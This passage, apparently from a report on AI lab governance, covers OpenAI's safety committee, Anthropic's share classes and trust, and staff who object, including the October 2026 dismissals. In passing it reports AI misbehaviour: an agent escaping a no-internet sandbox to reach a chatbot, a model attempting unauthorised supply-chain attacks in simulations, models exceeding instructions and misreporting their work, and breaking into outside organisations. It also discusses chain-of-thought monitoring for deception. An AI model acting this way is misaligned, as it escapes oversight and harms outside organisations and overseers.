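OpenAI's agreement with California gave the SSC the power to halt this release. Since Astra came out, the committee must have either cleared it or not intervened. *Path to Astra* doesn't mention the committee, the SAG or any executive by name, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone argued for a longer delay. OpenAI disclosed a little more in 2024, when it said that the SSC and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, released that September.

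The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These attacks involve tampering with software that other organisations rely on. The institute's simulations and OpenAI's tests measured different things, so both results could be right. But if the SSC saw only OpenAI's results, it would have had a more favourable view of the model than the institute did.

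OpenAI stopped again after an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after fifteen minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It is not clear whether OpenAI's thirty-minute rule for critical alerts was in force at the time or covered this alarm. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most powerful models until it had added more safeguards.

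Of these decisions, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September probably cost OpenAI the most revenue. The model wrote better than its predecessors and needed less help with long tasks, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, and OpenAI shelved the model just before its annual developer conference, where it often announces products, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. No published account names who made the final decision.

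OpenAI gave up less than it might seem by holding the model back, for two reasons. It expects to train further GPT-6 models from the same base, so it has lost a launch but not most of the work. Customers would also have noticed the faults. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permission and making it persistent enough to finish hard tasks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A business that lets a model work on its accounts doesn't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did, so a head of product might also have voted to hold this model back.

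A veto is really tested when its holder says no to a release the chief executive wants. No published account of the 2026 pauses describes such a disagreement, and Altman had publicly agreed that month that the industry should slow down. The closest case on record comes from Kolter, who testified that the SSC formally asked OpenAI to delay two models, which is weaker than ordering a delay.

### Formal and real authority

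A board can have the full right to stop a launch and still rarely make a difference, because it depends on other people to tell it what the AI model can do. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a boss has the formal right to choose between several projects, and a subordinate can investigate them and propose one. Some projects would be disastrous, so someone who knows nothing about them does better choosing none than picking at random. The boss and the subordinate prefer different projects, though each would get some benefit from the other's favourite.

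Suppose the boss is the board of an AI company and the subordinate is its management. The options might be to launch a model now, to launch it in two months, or to launch it now without access to the internet. The board learns how good each option is with probability *E*, and management learns it with probability *e*. There are three possibilities:

1. The board is informed, with probability *E*. It chooses its own favourite, whatever management wants.
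2. The board is uninformed but management is informed, with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Management proposes its own favourite and the board accepts, because it expects that option to be better than doing nothing.
3. Neither is informed, with probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*). The company launches nothing.

In the second case, the board has formal authority and management has real authority. If *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9, management's proposal prevails with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72. The board gets its choice 20% of the time, and nothing happens in the remaining 8%. If the board becomes better informed, so that *E* = 0.5, management's proposal prevails with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside the companies knows how well informed their boards are. The board has the same formal power at both values of *E*, and making its veto stronger on paper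 would change neither result.

Aghion and Tirole also found a drawback to a well-informed boss. Management investigates partly because it hopes to get the option it prefers, which happens only when the board is uninformed. Raising *E* from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the reward for investigating by three-eighths, so management will probably do less of it.

Whether this matters depends on how much the board gains and how much less effort management makes. Suppose the board's favourite option is worth 1 to the board and management's is worth 0.5. With *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9, the board's expected payoff is 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.56. Raising *E* to 0.5 increases the payoff to 0.725, and if *e* then falls to 0.6 because management has lost interest, the payoff is still 0.65. In this example, *e* would have to fall below 0.24 for learning more to leave the board worse off, leaving aside what it spent on learning.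 A safety committee probably shouldn't worry much that asking hard questions will discourage managers from testing their models.

The model assumes that the board's information doesn't depend on management, that an informed board always gets its way, and that the company does nothing when nobody understands the options. It also leaves out harm to people outside the company. AI companies differ from the model on each of these points, and most of the differences help explain how a veto fails.

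### How a veto fails

Executives can influence *E* because they brief the SSC, so the people who want a launch help decide how much the committee knows about it. Without lying, they could put a worrying result deep in a long report or describe a test as "passed with mitigations", and a committee of part-time directors might never ask what the mitigations were. In the Indian test, the joint safety board got no briefing.

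Management has less control over what the board knows if the board also hears from people who don't want the launch. The SSC's promised contact with safety teams and its chair's right to attend the company's board meetings could therefore strengthen the committee more than a more clearly worded veto would.

A board could also refuse to approve what it doesn't understand. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed board accepts management's proposal because their interests are close enough that the proposal is probably good for both. If the proposal might be a disaster for the public, the board would do better to reject it until it knew more. That would give management a strong reason to keep the board informed, but it would also delay some safe models.

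A short testing period leaves everyone less informed, including the safety staff. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the original GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to sources who spoke to Fortune (2024). In the theoretical model, a company that doesn't understand its options launches nothing. In practice, a company has usually announced a launch date and keeps to it unless the testers find a danger. A short testing period therefore favors the product team, whose launch goes ahead if the testers find nothing in time.

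OpenAI disputed that it had cut corners. According to the Sun Journal, a company representative said he had realized in April that time would be tight and had agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff also rehearsed the tests for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

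The fallback plan was sensible because it gave OpenAI something else to launch on the day, which made it much easier for a tester to say no. But it could not help with a danger that took more than nine days to find. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, described the general problem to TIME. He said there is "a very clear economic advantage" to having the best model on the market for longer, but more time for testing lets researchers be more confident that a launch is safe.

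The people who inform a board usually depend on management for their budgets and jobs. Leike complained that Superalignment had struggled to get enough computing power. In October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which Miles Brundage had led, and moved its staff to other teams. Neither team could block a release, but a board relies on such staff to find problems that the product teams have missed or would prefer not to mention. If management closes the team, *E* falls even though the board's formal powers stay the same. The remaining staff may also conclude that objections are unwelcome and raise fewer of them.

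Even a well-informed board can lose if enough people threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. Aghion and Tirole's model leaves this out, because an informed boss in it always gets what she wants. Suppose instead that the board is informed half the time but gives in to pressure in half of those cases. With *e* = 0.9, the board's choice prevails 25% of the time, and management's prevails 0.45 + 0.25 = 70% of the time. That is almost the same as management's 72% when the board was informed only a fifth of the time, so giving in cancels out nearly everything the board gained by knowing more.

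After Altman returned to OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Anthropic's legal structure is different from OpenAI's, but no legal structure can stop researchers from resigning together or oblige an investor to fund the next round. Researchers who hold a lot of equity lose money if a release is delayed for long, and if they side with the chief executive, directors may be left in control of a company without the people needed to run it.

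Staff could use the same threat to quit in support of a safety decision. If a chief executive overruled a respected safety lead and two hundred researchers said they would quit, he would probably reconsider. When Superalignment's leaders left OpenAI in 2024, too few colleagues left with them to make the company change course. Whether staff use the threat to support or oppose a decision depends on whether they think it was right, so a board that explains its reasons to them is more likely to keep their support.

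### What the public record misses

OpenAI appears to have become much more willing to stop training or a release. Most of the known cases from 2022 to 2025 involve avoided reviews, a defeated board or doubts that were set aside, while most of those from 2026 are pauses. Some of the change must be real, since OpenAI halted training and withheld a model it had planned to sell. But some may reflect a change in sources, because most of the earlier cases came from former employees and witnesses in a lawsuit, while OpenAI announced the later ones itself.

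A company has much more reason to announce that it paused a dangerous model than that it overruled someone who wanted a pause. Suppose safety staff ask for ten delays in a year. Management agrees to four and announces all of them, and one of the six refusals leaks. Outsiders then know of five requests, four of them successful, and conclude that safety staff get their way 80% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

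OpenAI's contracts used to discourage former employees from revealing that a safety objection had been overruled, because they risked losing shares that could make up most of their wealth. When Kokotajlo resigned in 2024, he refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and thought he might lose shares worth about $1.7 million by refusing. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and would drop the clause and release former employees from it.

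Successful objections can also go unreported. A safety lead may informally persuade a product team to drop a risky feature, and nobody announces that. If the tests of GPT-4o had gone badly and OpenAI had launched the earlier version instead, customers might never have known. Former employees who talk to journalists are also more likely to have left angry than satisfied, so the cases before 2026 may make OpenAI look worse than it was. Public information is not enough to tell whether unreported objections more often succeeded or failed.

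An overruled objection can also take years to become public. The Indian test took place in 2022 and became widely known in June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, and Murati's testimony about the safety board came in 2026. If executives overruled somebody during this year's pauses, outsiders may not hear of it before 2028. Companies could shorten the wait by publishing each year, without naming any models, how many delays their safety staff requested, how many management refused, and how many of those refusals the board reviewed.

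## How do boards and investors hold safety decisions to account?

If a chief executive refuses a delay that the safety staff wanted, the board is usually the only body inside the company that can require an explanation. Whether it does depends on who appoints the directors, who can remove them, what they hear about the models, and what they can do to management. Investors can normally vote a board out, but OpenAI and Anthropic have taken most of that power away from their investors, and at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX the founders hold it.

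### OpenAI: almost the same people on two boards

The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. It also chooses the members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The Foundation's sitting directors choose new directors themselves, as at many charities, and OpenAI's investors have no vote in that choice.

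When OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024, Altman was a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter can read a test report critically, and Nakasone knows about cyberattacks. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so at least one member had been willing to oppose him.

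OpenAI appointed another specialist, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026. He had been one of Anthropic's trustees until April 2024, when he left to become head of AI safety at a US government institute. His role at OpenAI includes an observer's seat, which normally allows someone to attend a board's meetings and read its papers but not to vote. He may still make a difference by pointing out what a reassuring summary leaves out, except on the matters from which he recuses himself.

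At the time of the restructuring, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's. This is the weakest part of OpenAI's arrangement, because it made the actor and the forum, in Bovens's terms, mostly the same people. If OpenAI Group's directors approved a launch after cutting the testing time and somebody complained to the Foundation, nearly everyone hearing the complaint would have taken part in the decision.

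OpenAI could fairly reply that directors who sit on both boards know more, because a separate Foundation board might meet a few times a year and depend on whatever management chose to send it. But OpenAI could get much of the same benefit by giving separate directors the access to meetings and papers that Kolter already has as the SSC's chair.

The SSC can halt a release, but only OpenAI Group's board can dismiss a chief executive who keeps proposing unsafe ones. If the board's directors refused, the Foundation could replace them. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board, so they would have to vote to remove themselves.

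### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each in the largest recorded initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public), according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

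Buyers received one of the five classes of shares that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, describes:

| Class | Who holds it? | What can the holder vote on? | Does it carry a financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders control | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
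| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | The election and removal of a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share whose votes adjust to stay at 50.1% of the combined Class A and Class F vote. If Class A shareholders have 1,000 votes, for example, Class F has about 1,004. The founders can therefore sell shares, or let Anthropic issue billions more, without losing their majority.

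Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can direct it. Dario Amodei would therefore need three co-founders to agree with him. If the founders fail to reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The founders' disagreement would then give public investors considerable influence.

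Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and the new arrangement was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In September 2026 the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, which it had modelled on the control held by the founders of Palantir, a software company (The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026)).

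### Who oversees Anthropic's management

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Class A and Class F shareholders elect the other three, which in practice means the founders do. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of those three seats, and Anthropic had not yet named anyone for the third in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board, and she is both the chief executive's sister and one of his senior managers.

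Under the original design, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Directors chosen by the trust became a majority only when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, according to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment.

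The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company could influence who joins. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. Other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Anthropic has also appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led a California working group on advanced AI.

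All five trustees are accomplished, and people with secure reputations may find it easier to say no. But Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in its trustees, and none of the five made their name as an AI safety researcher. Christiano, who did, left the trust in 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which examines the prospectus, the blogger thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters most for technical disputes. Bernanke can probably tell when people at an institution are deceiving themselves about a problem, but he would need help to judge whether a model had deliberately done badly on a test.

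Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters article that KSL carried. The trust chose both. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has long experience with regulators who can refuse to approve a product. Neither man has Kolter's background in machine learning. If the safety staff and the chief executive disagreed about what a test result meant, the committee would probably have to decide which experts to believe.

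Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect a majority of its board. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its own. Its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express. The trust is meant to be independent of management, so it is odd that its power over the board legally allows a manager to help nominate directors.

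The directors and trustees hear about safety mainly through the Risk Reports, usually after management has approved them. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), the company's charter also requires that the trust receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives the trustees time to object or to talk to the directors they elected, but it doesn't give them a vote.

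NDTV Profit notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. It would have to persuade the board to do so, or remove its own directors and elect others who would. It also has no direct power over a release, apart from its veto over Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk analysis.

### Who wins if the trust and the founders disagree?

Suppose the safety and risk committee wants to hold back a model for two months, Dario Amodei wants to launch it, and the committee takes the dispute to the full board. If all four of the trust's directors support the delay and the other three oppose it, the delay wins four to three. The founders did not choose those four directors, but they need to persuade only one of them for the launch to win by the same margin.

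An empty seat could also change the result. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026. The trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, according to loops, so for about five months its directors held three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive had an extra vote to break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over a release, Amodei would have won. The trust could have filled the seat at any time, and it is hard to see why it waited through a summer in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations.

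The trust may also lack full control over one of its four seats. Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, and thezvi describes one of the seats as "trickier" than the others. Some accounts say the seventh director needs the nominating committee's consent, but this is unconfirmed. If it is true, the trust can count on only three of the seven seats, and a committee that includes Daniela Amodei has a say in who fills the seat that decides close votes.

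If the trust loses a vote because one of its directors sided with the founders, it can replace that director. This would probably take days or weeks, because the trustees have to agree, find a candidate and give that person time to understand the dispute. The model may be released by then. The trust's power over the board is therefore better suited to long-running disagreements, such as whether the chief executive takes safety seriously, than to disputes over a launch that is days away.

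The founders cannot remove the trust's directors by themselves, because Class F carries no vote on those seats. But thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees would vote through Class E, where an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to bring back their chief executive in November 2023, but Anthropic's staff may be able to get a similar result by voting.

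The employees could therefore decide the outcome of an open fight. The trust would lose if they sided with the founders, but if they stayed neutral, it could replace its directors until four were willing to dismiss the chief executive, assuming it fully controls all four seats. A sensible trust would avoid a confrontation unless it expected the staff to stay neutral, so the founders might get their way in many smaller disputes without a vote.

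The balance will change once most of the founders have gone. A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, according to Libnanews. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors that the trust doesn't elect. The board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, making it harder to replace the whole board quickly. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have worked together since, so the change may be many years away.

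### Was the trust ever powerless?

In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic was asking the public to rely on a body whose powers nobody outside could check. Anthropic had said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large, and it had kept the trust agreement secret. If Amazon, Google and a few other investors together held enough shares, they might be able to abolish the trust as soon as it became inconvenient. The trust was also short of trustees, since Christiano and Jason Matheny had resigned within five months of each other.

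Outsiders then tried to work out the rules from the company's charter. AI Lab Watch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found a clause with several thresholds, one of them 85% of the shares that could vote, but doubted that this was the rule Anthropic had described. The amended charter that loops read in October 2026 contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust, and the trust's special share could not be converted into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. But loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had still not published. A second unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might also commit the trust to choosing directors in a particular way.

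The prospectus answers part of the 2024 argument. Critics could not be sure that the trust would ever control the board, but Anthropic has now told investors, in a document for which it is legally liable, that the trust elects and removes a majority of directors. Amazon and Google would also now find it harder to overthrow the trust, because they receive Class N shares, which have no general vote, and because all the Class A shareholders together cannot outvote the founders.

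If thezvi is right about the founders and employees, the worry that somebody could overrule the trust was correct. This is an improvement if you thought the danger came from investors who wanted faster releases, but it makes matters worse if you thought the trust existed to restrain the founders, because they now hold half of what they need to overrule it.

No document could show whether the trustees would use their power when doing so had drawbacks. They are not known to have removed a director or forced a delay against the founders' wishes. Perhaps they never needed to because the founders listened to them in private, but the public record would look the same if the trustees had never disagreed with management.

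There is also a case for letting somebody overrule the trust. The trustees choose their own successors and answer to no voters. If they became incompetent, or used their power over the board to pursue a private cause, someone would need the power to stop them. The trust agreement reportedly lets the company and some large, long-standing shareholders enforce its terms, which would help if the trustees broke the rules but not if they made bad decisions within them. The founders and employees understand the company well enough to judge the trustees, but they also have a lot of money at stake.

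### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares to the public in June 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) likens Anthropic's plan to these arrangements.

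None of the three has anything like the LTBT or the OpenAI Foundation. The founders' votes decide who joins and leaves the board, and the directors learn about AI safety from management. The boards of Meta and SpaceX can formally dismiss their chief executives, but a director who tried would depend on Zuckerberg's or Musk's votes to stay on the board.

Alphabet is slightly different because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could replace him if he released something reckless, so he answers to them. But a founder who wanted the reckless release would face no such check.

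Anthropic spreads its founders' power more widely than Meta or SpaceX does. Four of the seven founders have to agree before they can use the Class F votes, and the trust elects most of the board. The Straits Times cites the four-founder requirement in Anthropic's favour, but its value depends on how independent the founders are of each other. Two are siblings, all seven left OpenAI together, and they have stayed united for more than five years. That record is good for running a company, but it suggests that they would rarely outvote the chief executive.

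Meta also shows what can happen when a founder is free to ignore investors. Shareholders had tried for years to raise children's safety at the company's annual meetings, and Meta had resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. Investors sometimes want a company to take fewer risks, as these shareholders did, but Zuckerberg's votes meant that they could not force Meta to do so. The settlement doesn't prove that they were right about every proposal, but it is a large sum to pay over a problem that others had already pointed out.

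### Should investors have more say?

People who buy Anthropic's Class A shares take on a large financial risk and get almost no control. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. It also warned that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that investors would find it harder to remove directors.

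The investors' case is partly about money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company has to weigh the public benefit against their interests. Investors can also make a more general argument about power, which is that executives make mistakes, become too attached to their own plans and stay too long, and it is usually shareholders who remove them. Most large American companies have moved to electing every director every year for this reason. An investor could fairly say that Anthropic is asking for an exception to a rule that exists because earlier founders also believed their judgment was unusually good.

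The companies' case starts from the harm that a dangerous release can do to people outside the company. Investors have good reason to care about dangers that would reduce the share price, and less reason to care about others. The pressure that OpenAI's investors put on its board in November 2023 supports this worry. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its directors would face decisions with consequences far beyond the company, and needed the incentives and accountability to balance profit against the public benefit.

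Anthropic says it has already given up revenue for safety. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could spend its computing power on research and safety. The first example is stronger evidence because customers wanted Mythos Preview, whereas a company short of computing power might have skipped image generation for purely commercial reasons.

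On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and release. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares still rose more than 34% on their first day, but this is weak evidence that investors would accept an expensive pause, since they may have thought one was unlikely. thezvi, who wants Anthropic to be more cautious, read the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

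Founder LLC protects the founders from investors' votes, but Anthropic still needs investors' money. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, it would take in about $68 billion in those twelve months. It also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, so it could afford to delay its next model by a few months. If the delay lasted two years, it would probably have to raise more money from investors, who could ask when the model would be released.

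The founders are also large investors. The prospectus attributes roughly 240 million Class A shares to each of them, including some options and other awards. Each holding would be worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If news of a pause cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so only about $400 million of that loss would come out of what they plan to keep. The pledge considerably reduces their conflict of interest, but the prospect of losing $400 million could still affect a person's judgement, and so could the thought of what a charity might have done with the other $1.6 billion.

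Anthropic's founders have the votes to prevent any investor from overruling them, whether they want to hold back a model or release it too early. This makes the public safer only if the founders are more careful than their investors would be, which they probably are at the moment. But the Class F share gives them the same power if they change their minds, and four of the seven can outvote the other three.

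Giving investors back their votes would be a poor remedy, since most of them bought the shares to make money. The trust is better placed to restrain the founders because its members don't profit from a launch. To do this, it needs to keep all four seats filled, have at least one trustee who can argue with the safety staff about evidence, and be hard for the founders to overrule. Anthropic could make overruling the trust harder by requiring the founders to publish their reasons, and the trustees' reply, before any vote to do so. Employees would then know what the dispute was about before they took sides, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023.

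## What say do staff have, and what protects those who object?

Employees of an AI company often see a danger before its board does, so they can fairly ask the people who hold internal safety authority to listen when they report a risk. They also bear much of the burden when a safety body stops or delays their work, which gives them a separate claim to hear its reasons.

A researcher who finds that a model hides its plans is making the first claim. Her claim rests on what she knows, so it would be just as strong if the decision didn't affect her. An engineer whose launch slips by three weeks is making the second. He may know nothing about the risk, but the delay has set back his work, and he can't tell whether the decision was fair without an explanation. Anderson's complaint that employers treat their reasons as none of their workers' business applies mainly to his case. A company could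 meet the engineer's claim and still neglect the researcher's if it explained every delay in detail but ignored staff who asked for a delay.

### Leaving, protesting and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining or protesting (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and gives them more reason to speak up first.

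When staff quit, management learns that something is wrong but not what it is. By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune. Some of them said why, but people also leave for better pay or a new project. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses the complaints that might have helped it improve. At an AI company, their departure also leaves a safety lead with fewer allies in the next dispute.

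Hirschman argued that when an organisation harms the public, its members cannot escape the harm by leaving. A researcher who resigns over a dangerous model can still be harmed by it, unlike a customer who stops buying bad bread. She may therefore stay too long, believing that things would be worse without her. Hirschman thought such people could instead resign in protest and keep opposing the organisation from outside.

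In a single week in February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, some of them very publicly, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a widely shared warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman then endorsed the idea of "pacing" advanced AI research, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. Coxon's resignation may have helped bring this about, but METR's alarming report on the Hugging Face attack had come out shortly before it, and researchers can't repeat this form of protest once they have left.

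Staff who stay can keep objecting, at some risk to their careers. In October 2025, a small nonprofit accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate it over California's AI safety law. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career" (Fortune, 2025).

Permission to object doesn't guarantee influence. Hirschman described officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War and stayed on as accepted critics. Their colleagues let them speak but discounted their objections because they were predictable. The same could happen to a safety lead who objects to every launch.

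### What the companies' own documents offer

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a possible violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which includes a hotline for anonymous reports. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG) recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This partly meets the engineer's claim to be given reasons, but he has to ask for the summary, and it need not explain why the chief executive accepted or rejected the recommendation.

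In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to tell the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) about possible breaches, with protection from retaliation. Staff could take complaints about the RSO to a board member. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. More recently, it began showing the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, which gives more people the evidence they would need to object.

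The reporting channels work best for breaches of a rule. A researcher who thinks the company has followed its policy exactly, but that the policy is too weak, has no breach to report. This matters more now that Anthropic relies on arguments about risk instead of a fixed list of safeguards. She can criticise these arguments if someone asks her to review them, but the anonymous channel was not designed for such criticism.

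Staff can also warn the right people without effect. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring tests of its newest models. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times, so it is indirect. If it is accurate, another hotline would not have helped, but requiring executives to answer such warnings in writing, with a copy to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), might have. The committee could then have asked about the answer before the attack.

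### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Mikita Balesni studied whether models behave as their developers intend.

The three had been arguing about how much of a model's reasoning people can see. Many models write out their working in a "chain of thought" before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of deception. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar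 one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a copy without the company's secrets.

Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt too, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs of the attack. They talked over OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR needed more access, while the head of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, wanted to keep METR from seeing the company's intellectual property.

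On 1 September, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, according to Balesni, and asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the chats with Greenblatt were set to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

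According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, the researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason: Korbak's was how he had communicated with METR, Balesni's was that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and Wang's was that she had opened an executive's email. Korbak says "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove that access, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. The three say they received no written explanation of what information they had mishandled. They deny leaking to The Information or sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the leaker.

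On 8 October they published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SSC, the SAG and the company's Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that nobody could tell what was now allowed if normal conduct had become grounds for dismissal. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups.

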